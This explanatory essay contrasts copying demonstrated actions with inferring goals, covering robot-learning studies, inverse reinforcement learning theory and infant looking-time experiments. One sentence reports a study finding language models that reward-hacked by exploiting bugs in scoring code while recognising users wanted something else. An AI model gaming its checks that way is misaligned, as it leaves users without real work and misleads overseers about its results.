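# Inferring goals versus imitating actions: which generalizes correctly to new situations?

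## Two ways to learn from watching someone act

People and machines can learn a task by watching someone else do it. Roboticists call this learning from demonstration, and psychologists call it observational or social learning. Both fields distinguish two methods. A learner can copy the actions, doing in each situation what the person did there, or it can work out what the person was trying to achieve and plan its own actions to achieve it. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), call these imitation learning and intention learning. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (2025), use the terms policy imitation and goal emulation for the same contrast in people.

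The two approaches tend to produce the same behaviour in situations the learner has watched, but they can differ in new ones. The difference matters in robotics, where a robot that learned a chore in one kitchen may have to do it in another, and in AI safety, where researchers have proposed that AI systems learn what people want by observing what they do.

### The red mug

Every morning for a month, a learner watches a person reach to the left side of a kitchen shelf and take a red mug. The person never touches the blue mug on the right. Then somebody swaps the mugs overnight, and in the morning the learner has to fetch the person's mug.

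At least three rules fit the whole month: "reach left", "take the mug on the left" and "take the red mug". Watching more ordinary mornings would not help to choose between them, because all three predict the same action. Swapping the mugs separates "take the red mug" from the other two rules, which both now lead to the blue mug. To separate those two, somebody would have to slide both mugs along the shelf so that the old left-hand spot is empty.

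| Rule | Ordinary morning | Mugs swapped | Both mugs moved to the right, in the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach left | Red mug | Blue mug | Nothing |
| Take the mug on the left | Red mug | Blue mug | Red mug |
| Take the red mug | Red mug | Red mug | Red mug |

Robots make this mistake. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models had learned simulated household tasks from demonstrations. The researchers swapped the positions of the object named in the instruction and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed it almost exclusively where the named object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. These models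 had an advantage over the learner in the kitchen, because the instruction told them which object to fetch.

Copying does not have to fail this way. *RageVLA* (2026), another imitation-trained robot model, was trained on data in which every object and fixture had a random position and orientation, and it received object positions as an input. Its performance fell far more slowly than that of π0.5 as objects moved further from their usual places. The equivalent in the kitchen would be a month in which the mugs stood somewhere different each day. The wrong reach is therefore partly due to demonstrations in which colour and place always go together.

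### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person or other agent took in them. MacGlashan and Littman write it as a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), where each s is a situation, or state, and each a is the action taken in it. One morning at the shelf gives two pairs: the mugs are in view and the arm moves left; the hand is at the red mug and the fingers close. The list does not include the goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) starts from the observation that a demonstration shows what someone did in a particular scene but does not directly show why.

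A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Reach left" is a simple policy. Behaviour cloning, the standard form of copying in machine learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation.

A *goal state* is a condition of the world that an agent acts to bring about. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe allow it to be a class of states. This suits the example, where the goal includes every state in which the person is holding the red mug, however they grip it and whichever side it came from.

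A *reward function* assigns a number to situations or actions. It can express more than a goal state can. For example, it can express that the person prefers the red mug, will accept the blue one when the red one is dirty, and dislikes waiting. A goal state is the special case that rewards reaching one condition.

*Planning* is the search for actions that score well under a reward function, using a model of what each action leads to. In the usual formulation, the planner maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that γ is 1 and that every step scores −1, except the step that puts the red mug in the hand, which scores 0 and ends the task. On an ordinary morning, "move left, close the hand" scores −1, and no other plan scores higher. After the swap, a learner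 that starts by moving left has to close on the blue mug, let go, move right and close again, for a total of −4. "Move right, close the hand" scores −1, so it is now the best policy, even though the reward function is the same.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a learner learned from and those it acts in later. The swap is one example. Repainting the kitchen wall is another, but it should make no difference, because all three rules still lead to the red mug.

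### The case for inferring the goal

The argument that goal inference will generalize better than copying has three premises:

1. **Stable goals.** A person's goals stay the same across more situations than the person's actions do.
2. **Recoverable goals.** A learner can work out the goal from the person's behaviour.
3. **Adequate planning.** A planner can turn the goal into suitable action in a new situation.

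The learner fetches the red mug after the swap if the person still wants that mug, the learner has inferred this preference from the month of mornings it watched, and it can plan a reach to the right. Any of these conditions may fail, each for different reasons.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the premise that goals are stable its best-known wording in 2000. They wrote that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted by Swamy and colleagues in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The reward function transfers better, according to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), because it still applies after a slight change in how actions play out, while a learned policy can become unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it.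 A copied policy has even more trouble in situations the demonstrator never entered. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the copying baseline repeats the expert's choices wherever the expert went and picks actions at random everywhere else, which can produce meaningless behaviour in a new environment.

The premise is false when the person wants something different in the new situation. Perhaps the red mug is for workdays and the swap happens on a Saturday. Baker and colleagues assume a single unchanging goal in their model for simplicity, but note that an agent's goals may vary between environments.

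Levy and colleagues simulated how much such changes matter. In their game, a mentor sends out boats to catch whichever of three kinds of fish is currently valuable. The learner sees which boat the mentor picks and what it catches, but not which kind of fish is valuable, and the valuable kind changes from time to time. Compared with a copier that gradually strengthens its preference for the boats the mentor chooses, goal inference did significantly better only when the valuable fish changed about once every five to ten days. With rarer changes, the copier had time to learn the right boats, and with more frequent ones, neither method was reliable. Compared with a copier that merely repeats the mentor's last choice, the advantage of goal inference shrank steadily as changes became more frequent. Each boat's usual catch stayed the same throughout, so the simulations cover a person changing favourite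 mugs but not the mugs changing places. They still show that goal inference helps only if a goal lasts long enough for the learner to infer it and use it.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function under which observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first characterize all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is generally more than one, so the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classes the problem as ill-posed. Baker and colleagues make the same point about how people understand each other in everyday life, noting that many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any stretch of behaviour.

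The premise fails when the demonstrations never separate the candidate goals, as in the shelf example. A learner that settles on "the red mug" after a month of identical mornings is relying on something besides the demonstrations, such as a general expectation that people care more about their mugs than about sides of a shelf. That expectation is usually sensible, but the demonstrations can't be used to check it. The premise can also fail when the person acts badly on the goal, for example by picking up the wrong mug while half asleep.

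An experiment by MacGlashan and Littman shows how planning can help a learner in a new situation. They trained two learners on four expert routes through a 30-by-30 grid of coloured cells. The expert headed for a blue cell and avoided red, green and purple obstacles. When the blue cell was moved, a decision tree trained to copy the expert's moves never reached it. A learner that inferred a reward function and planned 45 steps ahead reached it without hitting an obstacle.

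The result is stronger evidence about planning than about inference, because the researchers let the long-range planner's reward function depend only on the type of cell the agent was in. It could represent the goal "go to the blue cell" but not "go to that corner". In the kitchen, this would be like telling the learner in advance that colour matters and position does not.

This premise fails if the planner lacks the necessary skills or has a wrong model of the world. Zandonati and colleagues' system infers a person's intent from one to three demonstrations and plans afresh in each new scene, but its planner can only pick up, move and place things. If the mug is in a closed cupboard, knowing that the person wants it may not be enough. Skilful planning also doesn't make up for a mistaken goal. Ngo and colleagues point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that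 when the reward model is systematically biased, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently.

Planning also takes time. In the grid experiment, training took 0.27 seconds for the decision tree and 8 seconds for the long-range planner, and MacGlashan and Littman note that planning may take too long to be practical in complex tasks. In their method, a learner that looks zero steps ahead only copies actions, and the further it looks ahead, the closer it comes to full goal inference. Looking only six steps ahead, their learner still reached the moved cell, though it hit one obstacle on the way.

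People appear to mix the two as well. At the start of each block of the fishing game, Levy and colleagues' 226 participants twice saw the mentor take a boat with a 20 percent chance of the valuable fish, when the only alternative had no chance. Between those two observations, they saw the mentor take a boat with an 80 percent chance. The participants then chose between the two boats the mentor had taken. A copier would take the 20 percent boat, because the mentor used it more often and more recently, while a learner that had inferred which fish was valuable would take the 80 percent boat. On average, participants made the goal-based choice 62 percent of the time, and a tenfold increase in the reward made no detectable difference. *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) reports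 a similar mixture in a slot-machine task with two groups of 30 people. The model that best fitted the data relies more on copying when goal inference becomes unreliable.

### Predicting, representing and adopting a goal

People who discuss goal inference often conflate three abilities. *Predicting* means correctly anticipating what a person will do. *Representing* a goal means having information about what the person wants, in a form that can guide inference or action. *Adopting* a goal means making it one's own.

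A learner can predict what someone will do without representing their goal. The rule "reach left" correctly predicts every reach the person makes for a month. Even a correct prediction after the swap would not show that the learner had represented a goal, since a policy of moving the hand towards anything red would produce the same prediction.

People can also represent a goal without adopting it. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had 43 people watch others play slot machines that paid out food. The participants saw which machine each player chose but never the food that came out. They had already learned the players' tastes, and one player liked different foods from the participant. Participants then played for food they might have to eat, so copying that player would have led them to the foods they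 liked least. They chose the best machine for themselves equally often after watching either player. A model in which they used the player's tastes to work out what each machine dispensed, then chose by their own tastes, fitted almost every participant better than a model of copying. This held even when the copying model could reverse its values for the player with different tastes. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, tracked what the options were worth to the player, not to the participant.

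*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a helpful robot should learn what a person wants without wanting it for itself. In its example, a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. The robot instead has one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and it gets better at this as it learns the human's reward function. The paper models this as a game in which both players receive the human's reward but only the human knows the reward function at the outset. In the mug example, a robot that adopted the person's want unchanged would aim to have the red mug in its own gripper, whereas the helpful robot would aim for the person to have it.

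A system can represent the right thing and still act on something else. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's internal attention going from the object's name to the bottle in its new position rose from 0 to 30 percent, yet the arm still usually went to the old place. To test whether the model used this information, they blocked two routes from the instruction to the movement. By a stricter count than before, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the object's new location did influence the arm, but a learned link between the instruction and the old place usually outweighed it. Locating a named object is much simpler than representing what someone wants, but language models provide an example closer to the latter. METR's *Recent Frontier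 Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem, although their answers showed that they could distinguish this from what users wanted.

### What counts as correct

A learner generalizes correctly when it does what the person would want in the new situation, which requires more than competence. A robot can fail by groping at an empty spot on the shelf, or it can show every skill the task needs and still hand over the blue mug when the person wanted a different one. Machine learning researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues add in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the system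 must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

The standard is what the person wants, regardless of how the learner learns, so goal inference is not guaranteed to do better. Suppose the person has a stiff right shoulder, takes whatever is on the left because it is easier to reach, and does not care about colour. After the swap, the person would want the blue mug. The learner that copied "reach left" brings the blue mug, while the learner that inferred a fondness for the red mug correctly plans a reach to the right but brings the wrong mug.

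## How copying actions works and where it breaks

### Training and running a copier

To predict the person's recorded actions, behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that makes this total as large as possible:

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. If the person moved left and the policy gave that move a probability of 0.5, the pair adds −0.69 to the total. A probability of 0.9 adds −0.11, and a probability of 1 adds 0, the highest score a pair can get. The formula has no term for a reward, a goal or the consequences of an action.

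The policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts it in small steps that raise the total, and engineers check the result on demonstrations they held back. When they run it, the policy receives the current situation and picks an action, the robot carries it out, and the outcome becomes the next situation.

Problems start at this last step because the policy's own actions now produce the situations it has to handle, whereas in training every situation came from the person's behaviour.

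### Small errors that grow

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, measured in the situations the demonstrator visited. If its mistakes didn't affect the situations it faced later, it would make about Tε of them. But a robot carrying a mug across a kitchen can make many more, because one wrong step may take it somewhere no demonstration went, and it may then go wrong at every step that follows.

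Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let J be the expected total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

In outline, the chance that the learner makes its first error at any given step is, on average, at most ε. That error can spoil the current step and all the remaining ones, so it adds at most T to the total loss. Summing over T steps gives a bound of T × ε × T, or εT². The bound is tight in the sense that, for some tasks, the extra loss does grow with the square of the task's length.

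If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erring at each step and never recovers from an error, the chance that it is off course by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Summing this chance over every step of the task gives the expected number of steps spent off course.

| Expected steps off course, ε = 0.001 | 100-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, T²ε | 10 | 40 |
| Policy that never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 |
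| Policy that recovers at once | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss for a policy that can't recover, and only doubles it for one that can.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a policy on the demonstrations, runs that policy, and records the situations it gets into. The expert then labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds the labelled situations to the data, trains again on everything collected so far, and repeats. The bound becomes

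J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

where ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations gathered, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always get back on course within three steps, u would be at most 3, and an error rate of 0.001 would add about 0.3 to the cost of the 100-step task, besides the constant.

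The improvement depends on several conditions. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and a single policy has to do well across all the collected data. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If a mistake can't be undone, such as smashing a mug, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. Finally, DAgger needs an expert available to answer questions, whereas plain cloning can use old recordings.

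More recent theory is more favorable to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, instead of taking the error rate as given. They assumed that the learner can represent the expert's policy, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one policy covers every step. Training on log-probabilities, as in the formula above, then gives a loss that grows only in proportion to task length. Without further assumptions, questioning the expert interactively can't improve on this. If the expert's choices are partly random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss, adjusted for task length, did not increase as the task got longer.

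The theory is less settled for robots. These bounds count each action as right or wrong, but a robot arm can also be slightly off at every step. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that when a policy chooses each action from the current situation alone, its error can grow exponentially, as 2ᵀ over T steps. Many robot policies instead predict a short run of k actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before observing again, which reduces the bound to the order of (k+1)^(T/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, the bound falls from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁰, which is still too large to be a practical guarantee. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) obtains a bound that does not grow with the length of the task, but only for physical systems in which small disturbances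 die away by themselves.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on something that merely accompanied the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person. Its camera shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, nobody else is pressing the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well.

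De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several standard tasks by showing the learner its previous action. In the game Pong, for instance, they printed the last move as a small number on the screen. The policy trained with the number predicted held-back demonstrations better than the one trained without it, but played worse. They also cite earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V, where a policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

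*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the version of this failure that involves previous actions. In the kitchen example, the rule "keep doing what the arm was just doing" would predict almost every moment of a smooth reach, but a robot that followed it would never start one.

Compounding turns a small error rate into a large loss, but a causally confused policy may perform poorly in use even when it makes almost no errors on the demonstrations. The usual check on held-back recordings therefore does not reveal the problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low prediction error and poor performance.

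Interactive correction can fix causal confusion because the learner's own driving produces moments when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off, and the expert labels those moments "brake". De Haan and colleagues developed a method that needs orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, with each subset representing a different guess about what causes the expert's actions. They then queried the expert only in situations where the guesses led to the most different actions.

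The mug problem is harder because the learner's own actions never lead it to a kitchen where the mugs are swapped. On ordinary mornings, reaching left gets the red mug every time, so the learner never queries the expert about the swapped case.

More recordings of the same mornings won't help either, because all three mug rules already get the maximum score of 0. The same holds for a brake light that comes on every time the driver brakes. Extra demonstrations help only if they include cases where the competing cues differ. That may be why some of de Haan and colleagues' confused policies caught up after many more demonstrations while others failed completely.

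In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of more data by training robot policies on 25 to 100 percent of a standard set of simulated demonstrations. At every size, the success rate with swapped objects or changed requests was at least 34 percentage points lower than in familiar scenes. Changing the kind of data worked much better. On a real robot arm, they collected demonstrations in which the same instruction called for different movements in different layouts, and trained on matching pairs of these demonstrations. Success at unseen positions rose from 3 in 40 attempts to 35 in 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases.

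### Following a target that has moved

Standard scores can hide this weakness. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested three robot policies that had succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on a popular set of simulated tasks, this time moving the objects' starting positions or making minor changes to the task. Success rates fell steeply. The strongest policy, π0.5, still succeeded 38 percent of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two scored zero.

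*RageVLA* tested policies on picking up an object that had been shifted along one axis of the table. π0.5's success rate fell from 91 percent at 7 centimetres to 60 percent at 14, 40 percent at 21 and 11 percent at 28. At 35 centimetres it always failed, even in the half of the episodes where the object was still within reach. The policy trained on randomly rearranged scenes succeeded 87 percent of the time at 28 centimetres.

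In these tests the object moved before the robot started. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the target moves while the robot is reaching for it. The paper tested world-action models, which are robot policies that predict future camera images as well as actions, on grasping a roller with two arms in simulation.

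The researchers laid out a grid of 63 possible roller positions, 6 centimetres apart. They let the robot carry out 0, 8, 16, 32 or 48 actions towards a roller in the middle, then moved the roller to each position in turn and asked the policy for a new plan. Three repeats of each combination gave 945 trials. To measure how well the plan followed the roller, they calculated a gain:

gain = shift of the planned grip point in the direction the roller moved ÷ distance the roller moved

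A gain of 1 means the planned grip moves with the roller, and a gain of 0 means the grip stays put. The researchers averaged the gain over the positions where the policy had reliably grasped a stationary roller in separate trials, but measured success over the whole grid.

| Actions taken before the roller moved | Average gain | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 95.8% |
| 8 | 0.806 | 84.1% |
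| 16 | 0.636 | 67.2% |
| 32 | 0.225 | 30.2% |
| 48 | 0.078 | 19.6% |

After 48 actions, the robot was planning to grasp almost the same spot wherever the roller went. It had up to 400 more actions to correct itself, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain this. A second model gave nearly the same result: its gain fell from 0.885 to 0.063. In a task with two bottles, success fell from 100 percent to 67 percent for one model and 73 percent for the other after 24 actions, before either arm had touched anything.

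Park and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. These all start from about the same pose and reach for targets in many places, so the training data pairs the starting pose with many target positions, but pairs a pose halfway through a reach only with the target of that reach. If the target then moves, the policy receives a combination of pose and target that was not in its training data. Their experiment measures behaviour, not the mechanism inside the network, but their remedy supports this account. It predicts where a moving target will be, edits the camera image to show the target there and the robot back in its starting pose, and runs the same policy on the edited image to produce a plan. Success at grasping a moving roller rose from 10 to 83 percent without any retraining, which shows that the policy already had the skill but only used it reliably from familiar poses.

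### The case for copying

Copying has the advantage of needing no theory of how people turn goals into actions, so it avoids the mistake of inferring that the person with the stiff shoulder likes red. Foster and colleagues' analysis of copying does not even assume that the expert is any good.

The T²ε bound also holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1. A learner that matches the person closely enough will therefore do nearly as well as the person by whatever standard the person cares about, without knowing what that standard is. If the person always carries the mug upright and keeps it away from the laptop, a good copier will too, whereas a planner whose inferred goal is "red mug on the table" may take a shortcut over the keyboard. But the bound only covers the task as the person demonstrated it, so it doesn't apply once somebody has swapped the mugs.

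Cloned policies tend to stay close to behaviour they have seen, even in altered scenes. Chen and colleagues classified 381 attempts by π0.5 after changing the objects or the instruction. In 69 percent of them, the robot did something that matched its demonstrations, such as the original task or a different one from its training. Its movements lost all coherence in only 4 percent. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a robot will do something wild, but the familiar action can still be the wrong one. When told to put a plate on the cabinet, the robot smoothly put a bowl there.

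A faithful copier also reproduces pointless habits along with useful ones, as children sometimes do. It usually needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task, according to Zandonati and colleagues.

### Do large imitators infer goals anyway?

One objection to contrasting imitation with goal inference is that a large enough imitator will learn to infer goals without being explicitly trained to. Training favours whatever improves prediction, and knowing what people want helps predict what they will do. If the mugs were in a new place each day, a network that tracked the red mug would predict the person's reaches better than one that had learned to always predict a reach to the left.

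This is a good argument about varied data, but it does not apply to network size alone. If the training data were a month of identical mornings, representing the goal would not improve a network's score, however large the network was. Chen and colleagues note that in the robot demonstrations they studied, the instruction alone usually identifies the task, and in most groups of tasks the layout of the scene does too. A network can then predict well by recalling the movement that goes with the instruction.

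The network's design also matters. *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation* (2026) compared networks that had to predict how an action would continue. The internal state carried information about the goal from early in the action in a version with attention, which gives more weight to the most relevant inputs, but not in a version without it.

A network may encode the goal but not act on it, as Zhang and colleagues found with the moved wine bottle. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the networks' internal states with high accuracy. Yet in simulation, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. On real robots, the two policies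 tested completed the new request in 5.8 and 3.3 percent of trials.

Changing the internal state and watching what the robot does gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues replaced part of π0.5's internal state with the state it would have had for a different task, while the robot stayed in the original scene. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. But the robot never completed the other task. The replacement state also included information from the other task's opening image, so it may have carried a familiar destination rather than a goal. In *ManipScope* (2026), replacing internal states also changed a robot's planned actions, but the evidence did not establish that the goal had transferred.

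Researchers have come closer to this standard of proof with an agent that learned from rewards instead of by imitation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) located plans inside an agent that pushes boxes around a grid, then altered them to make the agent follow different plans chosen by the researchers. This worked in 56 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer and the type of change. The result does not show that imitation also produces plans or goals.

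*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is a reason to be cautious about inferring goals from weights, but it is little evidence about whether a large network's activity represents a goal while the network is running.

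A convincing test of an imitator would change only its representation of what the person wants. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this with a model that predicts other agents' behaviour, editing the model's representation of an agent's desire while holding the agent's beliefs and past movements fixed. In the kitchen, researchers would switch the represented goal from the red mug to the blue one and leave the camera image unchanged. The robot should then fetch the blue mug from places where it has never fetched it before, and find another route when something blocks the usual one. If it only replays an old movement, the edited representation is a label for a stored routine rather than a goal.

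An imitator that passed this test would still differ from a learner that plans for the inferred goal, because the imitator is trained to do what the person would do, including making the same mistakes. If the person is half asleep and likely to grab the blue mug, the blue mug is the better prediction, even if the imitator correctly represents that the person wants the red one.

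## Do infants expect a person to reach for the same object or the same place?

Psychologists have been giving infants a version of the mug problem since the 1990s. An infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for the same toy in the same spot, and then an experimenter swaps the two toys' positions. This is a *position-swap test*, which moves the apparent goal object to test whether the observer learned the object or the place. An infant who expects the hand to reach for the same toy in its new position may be showing *goal attribution*, which means treating another agent's action as directed at a particular goal.

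Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers infer it from either how long an infant looks at a finished event or where the infant looks before the event finishes. The two measures often lead to opposite conclusions.

### Woodward's toy swap

Amanda Woodward published the original experiment in 1998. It had four steps:

1. The infant faces a stage with two toys side by side. A hand comes in from the right, grasps one of them and stays there until the trial ends.
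2. The hand repeats the same reach until the infant's looking time drops to a set level. Psychologists call this decline habituation. Woodward allowed up to 14 trials for it.
3. The experimenter swaps the toys.
4. The infant sees two test events, three times each. In one, the hand takes its old path to the old place and grasps the new toy. In the other, it takes a new path and grasps the old toy.

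Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the new toy than when it followed the new path, although they had already watched the first movement many times. If they had learned only the hand's path, the new path should have surprised them more. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern, and six-month-olds showed it in a later experiment in the series. Three-month-olds usually look equally long at both events in the standard test. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* gives the usual interpretation, which is that the older infants had encoded the reach as directed to a particular object.

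Woodward also tested whether anything that touches a toy draws attention to it, so that infants remember the toy and notice when it changes. Nine-month-olds saw a rod about the size of an arm touch the toy, and six-month-olds saw a mechanical claw grasp it. Neither group looked longer when the rod or claw went to the new toy. Another control experiment indicated that the result with the hand did not come from the way it hid part of the toy.

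### What longer looking can show

Woodward's experiment uses *violation of expectation*, a method in which researchers treat longer looking as a sign that the infant did not expect an event. Critics object that infants may just look longer at whatever is visually new or striking. Even if surprise is the cause, the infant could be detecting something odd or trying to explain it. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes this question as still open.

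Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the critics' objection on 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They calculated two differences for each study:

response to the unexpected = looking at the first unexpected event − looking at the first expected event

response to visual novelty = looking at the first expected event − looking at the last familiar event

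In a toy-swap study, the expected event is a reach along a new path to the old toy, which looks different from the earlier reaches but fits the goal. The unexpected event is a reach along the old path to the new toy.

Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at expected but visually new events than at familiar ones. The standardized mean differences, which divide a difference by the spread in the data, are 0.290 (95 percent interval 0.208 to 0.372) for unexpected events and 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) for visually new ones. One test suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature on unexpected events, but another did not. Two methods of correcting for missing studies lowered the 0.290 estimate to 0.166 and 0.228, both still reliably above zero.

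The two responses also varied independently. Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty but not to unexpected events, while younger infants reacted more strongly to unexpected events but not to visual novelty. If both responses came from a single reaction to new sights, the same factors should have affected both, so these results are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism.

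The analysis provides less evidence about what infants expect, because it pools studies of people's actions with studies of physical events, such as a ball hovering in mid-air. An infant who had linked a particular hand with a particular toy would also find the new pairing unexpected, even with no idea of what the person wanted.

Looking time can also fail to separate infants' responses to novelty from their responses to a violated expectation within a single experiment. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, showed six-month-olds either a new object or an object that the experimenters had secretly switched for another. Looking time rose in both cases, but only social looking was higher after the secret switch.

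### Where infants look before the hand arrives

The second measure is closer to the situation of the learner in the kitchen, which has to predict before it acts. Cannon and Woodward (2012) showed 11-month-olds videos in which a hand grasped one of two objects three times. The objects then switched places, and the hand moved forward but stopped before its direction became clear. The infants tended to look ahead to the previously grasped object in its new place. They did not do this when a mechanical claw did the grasping.

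Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing this result. In *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019) ran five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds in total. They started with the design of an earlier study, in which infants had expected an animated fish to go to the same place, and changed it step by step until it matched Cannon and Woodward's. Cannon and Woodward's videos were not available, so for the last experiment they filmed new ones with the same objects, a green frog and a red ball.

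| Experiment | First looks to the old place | First looks to the familiar object | Average share of looks to the object, scored as in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fish that passes behind a screen | 51 | 28 | 0.34 |
| 2. Fish in full view | 47 | 37 | 0.45 |
| 3. Human hand | 65 | 45 | 0.43 |
| 4. Human hand, original timing | 83 | 36 | 0.29 |
| 5. Direct replication | 66 | 44 | 0.44 |

Chance on the original scoring is 0.5. None of the experiments came out above it, and the first and fourth were reliably below it.

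The direct replication's count of 66 to 44 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it treats several looks by the same infant as independent. When Ganglmayer and colleagues compared averages for each infant instead, the preference for the old place was not reliable, and on the original scoring the infants were at chance. The experiment therefore failed to find the original effect, but it does not establish on its own that infants expect the hand to return to the old place.

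The evidence for that conclusion comes from pooling experiments. A second laboratory tested 104 people, 34 of them 11-month-olds. These infants performed at chance when they watched a hand, but looked towards the old path when they watched an animated pig on a forked path. Across all six experiments, with 178 infants, the pooled correlation was −0.24 (95 percent interval −0.38 to −0.09), where a negative value means a bias towards the old place. This is a small to medium effect, and half of the experiments used a cartoon animal for at least part of the test.

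In the second laboratory, both the 32-month-olds and the adults expected the hand to go to the old place and take the new object. Adults understand that people reach for things they want, so failing this test doesn't show that someone lacks the concept of a goal. In the pig task, though, the adults looked first to the correct new path. An earlier study had found that adults look ahead to the object for both a hand and a claw, and Ganglmayer and colleagues could not explain why their result differed.

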